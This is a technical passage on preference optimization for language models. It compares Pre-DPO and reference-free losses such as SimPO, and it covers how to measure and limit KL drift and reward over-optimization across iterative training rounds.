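Pre-DPO, the method of Pan and colleagues, makes its own stronger reference, which is related to the policy by construction. It has three steps:

1. Train the SFT model on the preference pairs with DPO, or with a reference-free method.
2. Freeze the result and use it as the reference.
3. Return to the original SFT weights and train them with DPO on the same pairs against this reference.

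Pre-DPO changes the reference but not the starting weights, whereas an ordinary second round changes both. Its comparison with plain DPO also uses the same preference pairs, so it is one of the cleaner available tests of the reference, though the team also retuned β and the learning rate. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores. The first run is either DPO or SimPO, a reference-free method described below.

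| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO after DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO after SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B base | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Pre-DPO uses the model from a first run as the reference for a second. The second run beat that reference in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average, and in seven of eight on Arena-Hard, by an average of 2.6 points. The Mistral policy trained with Mistral Instruct as its reference did not overtake that reference.

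Pre-DPO trains twice, so the team ran plain DPO for two passes to test whether the extra training explained the gain. The Llama base model scored 10.5 after one pass, 11.0 after two, and 12.5 with Pre-DPO. The Instruct model's score fell from 36.3 to 35.2 with the second pass but reached 39.3 with Pre-DPO. More training against the original reference therefore doesn't account for the difference.

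Weaker regularization could also explain the gain, because the second run can move further from π0 than the first. Under the earlier formula for exact rounds, the tuned values for the Qwen base model, 0.005 and 0.2, combine to an overall β of 0.0049. This is close to plain DPO's β of 0.005, so by this calculation weaker regularization explains little of the gain. However, 0.005 was the smallest β in the search and worked best for plain DPO on both base models, so an even smaller value might have narrowed the gap. On the two Instruct models, the best β was not at the edge of the search range, and Pre-DPO still added 3.0 and 1.1 points after DPO.

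The pair weights offer a third explanation. The new reference puts more weight on pairs that the first run learned well, and Pan and colleagues argue that these pairs are the most suitable for the model. If so, the reference should work best on data it has seen. They split UltraFeedback at random into halves A and B and trained a reference on each. On half A, plain DPO scored 11.6, and Pre-DPO scored 13.9 with the reference from A and 12.9 with the reference from B. On half B, plain DPO scored 13.9, and Pre-DPO scored 14.1 with the reference from B and 13.8 with the reference from A. The order is as predicted, but plain DPO itself differed by 2.3 points between the two random halves, so differences of a point or less within a half are weak evidence about the mechanism. The agreement across the eight main comparisons is better evidence that the method works than this test is for the proposed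 explanation.

Liu and colleagues tried the same procedure earlier on the Mistral policy, using its best DPO checkpoint as the reference. The reference scored 16.24, and the retrained policy scored 16.75 at its best β, which was again 1.0. At the other four values of β, the retrained policy scored below the reference. A developer who tries Pre-DPO will probably need to search over β again, starting well above the value that worked in the first run.

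### What replaces the reference

Three well-known losses drop the reference. Write a(y) for an answer's average log-probability per token under the model in training, and odds(y) for p/(1 − p), where p = exp(a(y)). For one pair, in the notation of Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, with small changes, the losses are:

- Simple preference optimization (SimPO): −log σ(β·a(yw) − β·a(yl) − γ)
- Contrastive preference optimization (CPO): −log σ(β·log π(yw|x) − β·log π(yl|x)) − λ·log π(yw|x)
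- ORPO: −a(yw) − λ·log σ(log odds(yw) − log odds(yl))

CPO and ORPO each include the ordinary SFT loss on the better answer, which directly raises its probability and keeps the model close to text like the preferred answers. SimPO has no such term. It relies on length normalization and a target margin γ that is the same for every pair, whereas DPO's threshold is the reference's margin on each pair. With typical values of β = 2.5 and γ = 1.2, a pair has weight 0.5 when the better answer leads by 0.48 nats per token. This β is much larger than DPO's because it multiplies an average over tokens. For answers of 250 tokens, it corresponds to 0.01 per nat of total log-probability, the best value for the Mistral policy under DPO.

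The SimPO loss has no term that measures distance from the starting model. Meng and colleagues attribute the small KL divergence they observed to a low learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of language models to retain what they know. Without a term in the loss to limit drift, a longer run or a higher learning rate can move the model further from its start.

The theory leads to the same conclusion. Suppose we delete the reference from the DPO loss and change nothing else. Liu and colleagues prove that the resulting loss corresponds to maximizing

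average reward r(x,y) over answers from π + β·H(π),

where the entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own answers and is larger when the probability is more spread out. This is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. The proof repeats the derivation of DPO with an optimal policy proportional to exp(r/β), so the implicit reward becomes β·log π(y|x). The same objective results from DPO with a reference that gives every possible answer equal probability. In the earlier three-answer example with β = 1, the optimum is 9%, 24% and 67%, whatever the starting model's probabilities.

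A uniform reference is a strange choice for real text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are about e^2,300 strings of 200 tokens, nearly all gibberish, so sensible answers would need a reward advantage on the order of 2,000 times β to make up most of the optimal policy's output. Training doesn't end up producing gibberish, because it starts from a fluent model and the pairs contain none, but the objective itself doesn't prevent it.

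Liu and colleagues tested the plain reference-free loss on the Mistral policy. It scored 12.84 at its best β, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and its answers were about twice as long. It ranked 69.7% of validation pairs correctly, compared with DPO's 60.5%, so the better ranking did not produce better answers. A third variant kept the SFT model as the reference but removed the prompt from its input, so the reference measured only how likely the answer was as free-standing text. This variant scored 13.63, and its answers were only slightly longer than DPO's. Even a reference without the prompt seems to help keep answers to a reasonable length.

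Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that SimPO is this maximum-entropy loss plus length normalization and a target margin, and that neither addition follows from the theory. They suggest that the fixed margin works because reference margins vary little in practice. But their evidence is a plot of batch averages from DPO training, which hides the variation between pairs that a per-pair threshold responds to.

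### Do reference-free losses perform better?

Meng and colleagues reported gains of up to 6.4 points over DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Later comparisons that tuned each method had less consistent results. The scores below are length-controlled win rates. "Own answers" means that the answers in the pairs came from the model being trained or its Instruct version.

| Comparison | Pairs | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
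|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B base | UltraFeedback | 15.1 | 21.5 | 14.7 |
| Meng and colleagues, Mistral 7B Instruct | Own answers | 26.8 | 32.1 | 24.5 |
| Pan and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B base | UltraFeedback | 10.5 | 13.1 | – |
| Pan and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Own answers | 36.3 | 33.8 | – |
| Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B base | UltraFeedback | 24.8 | 34.7 | – |
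| Pan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Own answers | 52.2 | 51.7 | – |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 11.4 | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | 26.8 | 27.7 | 28.3 |

SimPO's largest lead is nearly 10 points, but DPO is ahead in three of the eight rows. Pan and colleagues think length normalization explains part of the pattern. In UltraFeedback, the shorter answer in a pair is on average 47% shorter than the longer one. In the pairs generated by their Instruct models, the gap is 22% to 30%, so normalization has less to correct. If they are right, SimPO's lead comes from its handling of length and has little to do with the missing reference. The lead should then shrink in iterative training, where the model generates its own pairs. The Mistral Instruct row is an exception to the pattern.

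Two comparisons from 2026 also show small gaps between DPO and SimPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports Arena-Hard scores of 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO with Llama 3 8B Instruct. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* reports that a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model averaged 6.33 across eight kinds of task before training, 6.45 after DPO and 6.62 after SimPO. ORPO's score fell to 2.12 on that model but matched DPO's 4.70 on SmolLM, another small model. SimPO also uses no reference model and scored highest on the Llama model, so the lack of a reference can't fully explain ORPO's drop there.

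### Rounds without a reference

All these comparisons use a fixed set of pairs, and Gorbatovski and colleagues explicitly exclude training on newly sampled answers. The nearest evidence on fresh answers comes from reinforcement learning. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize forum posts, sampling new answers throughout, and replaced the usual KL penalty with a reward for entropy. At a learning rate that worked well with the KL penalty, all three sizes over-optimized with the entropy reward, as the reward model's scores kept rising while the summaries got worse. Lower rates solved this problem for the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its SFT version even at a twentieth of the original rate. In the smallest model's stable runs, setting the entropy reward to zero worked about as well, so the entropy reward didn't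 account for their stability.

A KL penalty pulls a drifting policy back, but the entropy reward can push it further away, because the reward grows when the policy gives its own answers lower probability. Consistent with this, the KL divergence between successive policies kept increasing in the entropy runs. These experiments are a reason to be cautious about applying SimPO's results to iterative training, although each configuration ran only once and none used SimPO or separate rounds.

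A reference-free loss removes one link between rounds, because the previous model no longer sets each pair's threshold. The pair weights therefore don't all reset to 0.5 when a round begins, and the loss on a fixed set of held-out pairs measures the same thing in every round. If the reward stays the same, so does the exact optimum of the maximum-entropy objective, as with a fixed reference.

The previous model still generates the new answers and usually supplies the starting weights. Those weights matter more than under DPO because, without a reference model, the policy stays near them mainly because training is short and the learning rate is low. If three SimPO rounds each continue from the last, the drift can add up, and no term in the loss measures the total. Restarting each round from π0 limits the drift, but the model then has to relearn what it learned in earlier rounds.

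With CPO and ORPO, the previous model also influences training through the data. Their SFT term raises the probability of the winning answers, which in iterative training are the previous model's best samples. The term therefore pulls the new model towards a filtered version of the previous one, much as a moving reference would.

Replacing DPO with SimPO is a poor way to find out what the reference contributes to a multi-round result, because SimPO also adds length normalization and a target margin. A cleaner control keeps the DPO loss, the data and the starting weights, sets the reference margin to zero for every pair, and retunes β.

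## Measuring and limiting drift from the starting model

SimPO's loss has no term for distance from the starting model. DPO with a moving reference penalizes only the distance from the newest reference, so its penalty restarts at zero each round and excludes any drift from earlier rounds. To know the total drift, developers have to measure the KL divergence of the current policy from the starting model, π0.

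### Why small steps add up to more than their sum

In the three-answer example with β = 1 and a moving reference, each round moves the policy less than the one before:

| After round | KL from the previous model | Running sum | KL from π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 1.29 |

Drift from the starting model quadruples over the same rounds in which divergence from the current reference falls from 0.32 to 0.18 to 0.06. A log of only the divergence from the current reference would make the run appear to be settling down.

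The log-ratio of π3 to π0 is the sum of the three rounds' log-ratios, but the KL values average these log-ratios over different answers. Round one's own divergence uses answers from π1. The drift after round three uses answers from π3, which more often gives the answers whose probability round one raised. For exact rounds with the same reward and β,

KL(πT‖π0) = sum over rounds of KL(πt‖πt−1) + (1/β)·sum over rounds of (RT − Rt),

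where Rt is the average reward after round t. In the example, the second sum adds 0.72 to the 0.57 from the individual rounds. It is positive whenever the reward keeps rising.

For small steps, one round's divergence is about V/(2β²), where V is the variance of the reward over π0's answers. The divergence grows with the square of the reward's coefficient in the exponent, and T rounds make that coefficient T times as large. The total divergence from π0 is therefore about T²·V/(2β²), while the per-round divergences sum to about T·V/(2β²). With β = 10, the per-round divergences over three rounds of the example sum to 0.010 nats, and the total is 0.029 nats. With β = 1, the steps are too large for the approximation, which gives a total of 2.7 nats even though the total cannot exceed 1.61 nats, the divergence of a policy that always gives the best answer.

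Growth with T² also requires every round to move the model in the same direction. If rounds change unrelated features of the answers, the total divergence grows roughly in proportion to T. If round two exactly undoes round one, the total returns to zero even though each round's divergence was positive. Dividing the total by the sum of the per-round divergences is therefore a simple way to check whether rounds reinforce each other. A ratio near T suggests that each round repeats the same change, which could be real progress or the same bias in the judge.

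### Estimating the divergence

Summing over all possible answers is infeasible, so developers estimate the KL divergence from samples, which must come from the policy whose drift they are measuring. In the example, averaging log[π3(y|x)/π0(y|x)] over π3's answers gives the correct 1.29 nats. Averaging it over π2's answers, which make up round three's training pairs, gives only 0.82, and averaging it over π0's answers gives −2.37, which is −KL(π0‖π3).

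Each new round of iterative training begins by sampling from the latest model, so only the last round requires a separate batch of samples. Scoring the answers under π0 takes one extra pass. The estimate must use all the sampled answers, not just those selected for pairs, and they must be sampled at temperature 1 without discarding unlikely tokens.

Some published curves use fixed texts instead. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) measures divergence on the correct answers to an extraction task, across eight runs of a DPO variant. The divergence rose from 0.022 to 0.083 nats per token as the margin grew from 1 to 5, then stayed at 0.082 while the margin grew to about 7. The plateau applies only to those texts, and according to the paper, drift on other tasks may be larger.

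The simplest estimator of the KL divergence is the average of the log-ratios. It is correct on average, but a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though the KL divergence is never negative. Many RLHF libraries therefore add π0(y|x)/πt(y|x) − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero and makes every sample's contribution non-negative, but it becomes very large for an answer that π0 gives often and πt almost never gives.

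In the three-answer example, the corrected estimator has about a ninth of the plain average's variance after round one, but nearly 50 times as much after round three. By then, answer A has a probability of 0.6% but contributes more than a third of the estimate. A batch of 100 samples contains no A answers 56% of the time, and the estimate from those batches averages 0.83 nats instead of 1.29. The corrected estimator is therefore a poor choice for measuring drift that has built up over several rounds.

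In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured this problem on a GPT-2 model they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts and repeated each estimate many times. With one answer per prompt, the plain average gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the corrected estimator gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. They attribute the corrected estimator's bias to numerical instability and its variance to rare negative reviews, which were likely under the original model.

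Their own estimator calculates the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer, using the probabilities that both models assign to every token in the vocabulary. Adding these values over the answer gives an estimate that is correct on average, never negative and never more variable than the plain average. Its standard deviation in the experiment was 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples for the same precision. However, it requires both models' full next-token distributions, and most pipelines save only the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

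Even the plain average is usable with enough prompts. Its standard deviation of 0.16 nats over 512 prompts implies a standard deviation of about 3.6 nats for a single answer, so an estimate from 20 prompts could be off by a nat or more.

The divergence for a whole answer is the sum of the token-level divergences, so it grows with length. After DPO with β = 0.01, the Mistral model that Liu and colleagues trained wrote answers 75% longer than before. That would raise its divergence per answer by 75% even if the divergence per token stayed the same. A per-token average removes this effect, but repetitive text can lower it. When the trained model repeats itself, both it and the starting model can predict the next token easily, so a long repetitive passage adds many near-zero values to the average. Roe and colleagues had the same problem with perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to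 a model, so they also computed it on short blocks without the surrounding text.

Papers also report drift in different units. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that iterative DPO on mathematics ended 0.0031 nats from the reference when training sampled two answers per prompt, and 0.0071 nats when it sampled 16. Numbers this small are probably per-token averages, so they are not comparable with the 6.76 nats for film reviews. The comparison within the paper still shows that the sampling budget affects drift even when the loss stays the same. A complete report of drift would give the divergence per answer, the average answer length, the standard error and the model used as the reference point.

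### What a given amount of drift means

A model has to move away from π0 to improve, so drift is not harmful in itself. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning and found that a larger coefficient generally reduced changes in the model's alignment, whether those changes were harmful or beneficial. If π0 has a flaw that preference training should correct, staying close to π0 preserves part of the flaw.

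The same training pressure can also produce different amounts of change. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracks the stances models express during post-training. DPO strongly reinforced stances the SFT model already favoured, but only partly shifted it towards those it had disfavoured. A larger β made the changes smaller. SimPO, which uses no reference model, changed the stances less than DPO did, so the lack of a reference does not by itself imply greater drift.

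Two policies with equal drift can behave very differently. In the order used here, the KL divergence rises only slightly when a policy stops doing something that π0 often does. Suppose π0 ends its answer at a certain point with probability 20%, and training makes that ending 22,000 times less likely. The divergence at this position is only 0.22 nats, although the answer now almost always continues. In the opposite order, it is 1.8 nats. At small β, Liu and colleagues found extreme changes in token probabilities, by factors this large. Measuring the divergence in both orders and listing the tokens that changed most would reveal such cases.

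Simple text statistics can also reveal drift. In one of Roe and colleagues' iterative DPO runs, average sentence length had fallen sharply by the fourth cycle, while the coherence score from a language-model judge dropped only slightly.

### Over-optimization within a single run

Drift matters most when quality begins to fall as drift increases. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed that this happens in DPO-type training even without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts, using DPO and two related losses, each at seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The models' win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew.

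With a weak penalty, the best checkpoint often came after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was more resistant, especially with identity preference optimization, whose loss targets a fixed margin. Correcting for length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

The win rate fitted well to a formula from earlier work on reward models, d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are fitted constants. The win rate therefore rises steeply over the first few nats of divergence, flattens and then declines. For DPO, the training loss and reward accuracy had almost no relation to the win rate, so a developer can't use either to find the peak.

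Later work tries to raise the curve or delay its fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* uses importance weights to correct for the difference between the answers in a fixed dataset and those the current policy would write. The correction helped most when regularization was weak, which is when the two sets of answers differ most. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) varies the penalty strength β across pairs. Its method, ε-DPO, reached a higher peak than DPO and a better balance of quality and divergence than TR-DPO, which moves the reference during the run. This suggests that a fixed reference with an adaptive penalty may provide some of the benefit of a moving reference.

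These experiments all train once on existing pairs. Iterative training supplies new answers each round, which could correct the errors that a policy has learned to exploit, but it also gives the policy more opportunities to exploit any errors that remain.

### Over-optimization across rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this question by fine-tuning the language model Pythia-410M, with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The team used these labels to train a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters. They then trained the policy on the small model's scores for 6,000 steps of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and used the gold model to measure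 the policy's true progress. Most configurations ran with eight random seeds, and one with four.

In round one, the gold score collapsed once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the SFT model. By round four, configurations that restarted from the SFT model kept a positive gold score even at these distances, because the small reward model had been trained on answers closer to those it scored. Training it on the data from all rounds worked best. Averaging several rounds' reward models helped less, although the gap narrowed with larger reward models. Gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimization remained after the fourth.

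The team compared three ways of choosing each round's starting weights:

- Restarting from the SFT model was the most robust. The policy lost what it had learned in earlier rounds but kept the benefit of the better reward model.
- Continuing from the last policy was the least robust. The policy over-optimized again in round two and did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. With the same handling of preference data, the arm that restarted from the SFT model improved every round.
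- Interpolation lay between the two. It averaged the parameters of the last policy with those from which that policy had started. Performance improved steadily, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had over-optimized most did not recover.

These comparisons change the KL reference as well as the starting weights. In the interpolation arm, the KL penalty is measured from the same interpolated weights that training starts from, so the two move together. Continuing from the last policy is the extreme case of the same formula, so its reference presumably moves too. The arm that restarts from the SFT model keeps both the starting weights and the reference fixed.

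The anchor probably explains little of the difference, however, because the penalty was very weak. With a coefficient of 0.0001, a policy 200 nats from its anchor loses only 0.02 points of reward. The starting weights are the more likely cause. Continued training began each round far from the SFT model and reduced the variety of the policy's answers, which left less to learn from in later rounds.

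The results may not carry over to DPO. The policies moved exceptionally far, since 200 nats over answers of at most 256 tokens is at least 0.78 nats per token, about ten times the final value in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*. PPO also scores new answers with the reward model throughout each round, while DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. Many iterative DPO recipes keep the same judge throughout, so they lack the improving reward model that helped Wolf and colleagues' later rounds.

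The evidence from DPO itself on continuing from the last model is mixed. Continuing amplified traits in Roe and colleagues' experiment, where the reference also moved, and *TPMM-DPO* found a late decline with noisy labels and a moving reference. But *RLHF Workflow*, which kept the reference fixed, found no loss from continuing. Continuing seems safe if the previous round produced a good model, but risky if that round had already over-optimized.

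### Ways to limit drift

A developer can limit drift by choosing the reference, adjusting β, or changing the weights after training. The table shows what several options do to the three-answer example after three exact rounds. The interpolation row assumes that averaging parameters also averages log-probabilities.

| Method | Exponent on the reward | KL from π0 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
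| Moving reference, β = 1 | 3 | 1.29 | 1.92 |
| Reference mixed equally from π0 and the previous model, β = 1 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| Moving reference, β = 1, 2, 4 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 1.69 |
| Moving reference, β = 1, then halfway back to π0 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 1.60 |
| Fixed reference, β = 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.35 |

All these policies lie on one curve, and no other policy has a higher average reward at the same divergence from π0. If training were exact and the reward never changed, the methods would differ only in where on the curve they stop. Their practical differences come from training errors and changes in the judge.

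**A second KL term.** Alami, Abubaker and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models*, add a penalty towards the base model to SPIN, the self-play method described earlier. They replace KL(π‖πt) with

α·KL(π‖πt) + (1 − α)·KL(π‖π0),

where α lies between 0 and 1. Up to a constant, this equals a single KL penalty towards a reference proportional to πt^α·π0^(1−α). DPO needs only the reference's margin on each pair, and the mixture's normalizing constant cancels there. The developer can therefore compute α times the previous model's margin plus 1 − α times π0's, without building a third model. As with INPO, the exponent on the reward approaches a limit, here 1/((1 − α)β), if rounds are exact and the reward doesn't change.

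Alami and colleagues tested the extra term on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, comparing their method with the official SPIN code. Both methods drew rejected answers from the last two models, so the main difference was the reference. The term helped on some tasks but not all, so the evidence for better performance is modest. The argument for limiting drift is stronger because it follows from the algebra. *RSPO* (2025) extends the idea to penalties other than the usual KL divergence. This could be useful where KL with its arguments in the usual order barely penalizes a model that has stopped doing something.

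**A larger β in later rounds.** Doubling β each round gives the same final policy in the example as the equal mixture, but it weights the rounds differently if the judge changes. With rewards r1, r2 and r3 from three rounds, the mixture ends with an exponent of r1/4 + r2/2 + r3, while doubling β gives r1 + r2/2 + r3/4. The mixture is therefore preferable if the judge improves over time, as Wolf and colleagues' reward models did. A rising β is better if the judge becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers the judge was trained on.

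Rafailov and colleagues found that β clearly affected the divergence at the end of training, and *Value Drifts* found smaller changes with a larger β. Both varied β between runs rather than between rounds, so they only indirectly support raising β over successive rounds. When labels never contradict each other, the learning rate and number of steps may control drift more reliably than β.

**A total KL budget.** A developer can also decide in advance how far the policy may move from π0. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how this budget should depend on the amount of preference data. They model the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they prove that the average gain in true reward is at most

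s·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part of the bound holds because a policy within K nats of π0 can select only so strongly among answers. The second holds because the comparisons carry information only about answers that appear in them. Beyond roughly log(pM) nats, further movement cannot be based on what the data reveal about quality, and it risks exploiting errors in the reward model.

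To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true reward grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, and this curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when labels had no noise. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the suggested budget from 6.4 to 12.6 nats but the achievable gain by only about 40%.

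Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the formula is more useful for deciding how a budget should grow than for setting its size. The experiments also involved selecting among a fixed model's answers instead of training a policy. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection, including training in rounds, to future work.

If a developer divides a total drift budget of 12 nats over three rounds that all push the policy the same way, the small-step approximation allows only 12/9, or about 1.3 nats per round, rather than 4. Real steps are not always small or aligned, so the developer should treat this as a starting plan and measure the drift from π0 after every round.

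Interpolating between the final parameters and π0's reduces the drift without further training. A developer can produce models at several points between the two and choose one by testing them on held-out prompts. Interpolation also shrinks the errors from every earlier round, whereas a larger β in round three leaves the errors of round one in place. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, interpolation worked better than continuing from the last policy but could not fix badly over-optimized runs. Their method moved only part of the way back to the previous starting point, so moving towards π0 itself might work better.

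**Early stopping.** Quality can peak well before one pass through the data ends, so the developer should save several checkpoints in each round and compare them on held-out prompts. The judge for this comparison should differ from the one that labelled the pairs, because the policy may have learned to exploit that judge's errors. The best checkpoint, not the last one, should then generate the next round's data.

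Yamamoto and Kawahara suggest that stopping early and lowering the learning rate are interchangeable, because the total change in the parameters is proportional to the learning rate times the number of steps. Their results allow a partial check of this. They applied preference training to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model already trained on a set of articles, and tested it on multiple-choice questions without the articles in the prompt. It scored 56.2% before preference training.

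| Learning rate | DPO, best checkpoint | DPO, final | Style-debiased DPO, best checkpoint | Style-debiased DPO, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 56.6 | 50.6 |
| 0.0000005 | 56.0 | 54.6 | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| 0.00000025 | 56.5 | 56.3 | 58.0 | 57.2 |

At the highest learning rate, both methods lost about 6 points between their best and final checkpoints. DPO's best checkpoint came after 25% of the data and scored 52.8%. A full pass at a quarter of that learning rate has the same product of rate and steps, but it scored 56.3%. Smaller steps did better than stopping early here, although each setting had only one run, and the best checkpoints of style-debiased DPO varied by 1.75 points between seeds. Neither smaller steps nor early stopping made ordinary DPO clearly better than its starting model. Changing the pairs' labels and weights brought the larger improvement, and limiting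 drift cannot replace those changes.

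## What else changes between rounds

Even if a developer keeps the reference fixed and measures drift after every round, several other things usually change between rounds, and a plot of quality against round number shows only their combined effect. The table lists twelve items to look up in any multi-round recipe and how each can produce a gain or loss that could be mistaken for an effect of iteration.

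| Item | How it can look like an effect of iteration |
|---|---|
| Data generator | A better model writes better winning answers, and its mistakes are the current ones |
| Starting weights | Continuing from the last checkpoint adds training; restarting from π0 discards old errors along with old progress |
| Reference | A new reference weakens the limit on total drift and resets the pair weights |
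| Prompts | New prompts cover more topics, or happen to resemble the benchmark more closely |
| Labeller or reward model | A retrained judge labels better; an unchanged one may fail on unfamiliar answers |
| Pair selection | The same filter keeps different prompts once the model has improved |
| Number of pairs | A later round may add its pairs to the old ones |
| Total gradient steps | The round-three model has trained for longer than the round-one model |
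| Learning-rate schedule and optimizer state | Each restart brings back the peak learning rate and clears the optimizer's running averages |
| β | A different value changes how far the policy can move, and so does the same value with a moving reference |
| Extra loss terms | A term that imitates winning answers depends on who wrote them, so its effect changes with the generator |
| Checkpoint selection | Picking the best round on the test benchmark turns noise into an apparent gain |

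### Changes that are easy to overlook

An extra loss term can matter more than all the later rounds together. In the school mathematics experiment, Pang and colleagues reached 73.1% after one round with their added term for correct solutions, but only 61.8% with plain DPO on the same pairs. The term added 11.3 points, while rounds two to four together added 8.5. Someone who compared the full four-round recipe with one round of plain DPO could easily credit the whole 19.8-point lead to iteration. The starting weights mattered much less. Fine-tuning on the winning solutions before the first round left the full method at 73.1% and lowered plain DPO from 61.8% to 60.3%.

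Prompts often change because a dataset is too large for one round. *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (2024) splits a large collection of mathematics problems and uses about 160,000 prompts per round, because training on all of them in one round made it harder to keep the policy from shifting. For programming, it mixes new prompts into the old ones each round. Both choices are sensible, but a gain in round two then includes the benefit of training on new problems.

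The labeller can improve along with the policy. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Reward-guided Tree Search* (2024) describes two iterations of retraining both a policy and a reward model. Both models improved on almost all datasets, and the paper suggests that they strengthen each other. This is plausible, but measuring how much the policy gains from better labels would require an arm with a frozen reward model. Labels can also depend on the reference. The DICE method ranks new answers by the implicit reward of the previous round's model, so choosing another reference in one round changes the labels in the next.

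A filter can change the training data between rounds even when its rule stays the same. Suppose a developer samples eight solutions per problem and keeps a problem only if some are correct and some are wrong. If the model's success rate is 50%, this keeps 99% of problems, but at 90% it keeps only 57%. The easy problems drop out as the model improves, so later rounds train on fewer and harder ones. A plateau in round four may mean that few usable pairs remain.

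Restarts affect training even if every round has the same settings. Suppose the learning rate falls linearly to zero in each of three 500-step rounds. Round two starts at the peak rate, whereas a single 1,500-step run would be at two-thirds of the peak by then. If the software launches each round as a new run, Adam's running averages also restart at zero. Adam's bias correction then makes the first update move almost every parameter by the full learning rate, however small the gradient. Warm-up reduces this first step by starting the learning rate low.

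### Old and fresh answers in online DPO

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how often the data generator is updated. Every arm started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Offline DPO took all its answers from this starting model, and online DPO sampled from the current policy at every step. Semi-online DPO copied the current policy into the generator every 5, 10 or 100 steps. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, also used fresh answers.

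For mathematics, the team used competition problems and paired a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. For open-ended instructions, they used 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below are length-controlled, and GPT-4o judged both open-ended benchmarks.

| Arm | Math500 | Reference on math | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Reference on open-ended tasks |
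|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | – | 32.0 | 27.8 | – |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | Fixed | 39.4 | 38.2 | Fixed |
| Semi-online DPO, every 100 steps | 58.9 | Moving | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, every 10 steps | 57.2 | Moving | 61.1 | 43.0 | Fixed |
| Semi-online DPO, every 5 steps | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 | Fixed |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | Moving | 62.8 | 50.4 | Fixed |
| GRPO | 58.1 | Fixed | 59.1 | 54.3 | Fixed |

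The paper's main table of open-ended results seems to have two column headings swapped, so the numbers here are labeled the other way around. The way the errors are written and a second table both support this order.

On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, online DPO beat offline DPO by 5.0 points. Lanchantin and colleagues see this as a limitation of training on old answers. But according to the appendix, the reference stayed fixed in the offline arm and was updated along with the generator in the semi-online and online arms. The arms had the same β, learning rate and batch size, so the changes to the generator and the reference are the two obvious explanations for the gain.

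The team tried fresh answers with a fixed reference on math, but the answers became extremely short and the validation reward fell. Early in training, the model's shorter solutions were more often correct, so the preference pairs tended to favor short answers. With a moving reference, training stayed stable and answers slowly grew longer. The experiments lack an arm with old answers and a moving reference, so they can't show how much of the 5.0 points came from the fresh answers and how much from the reference.

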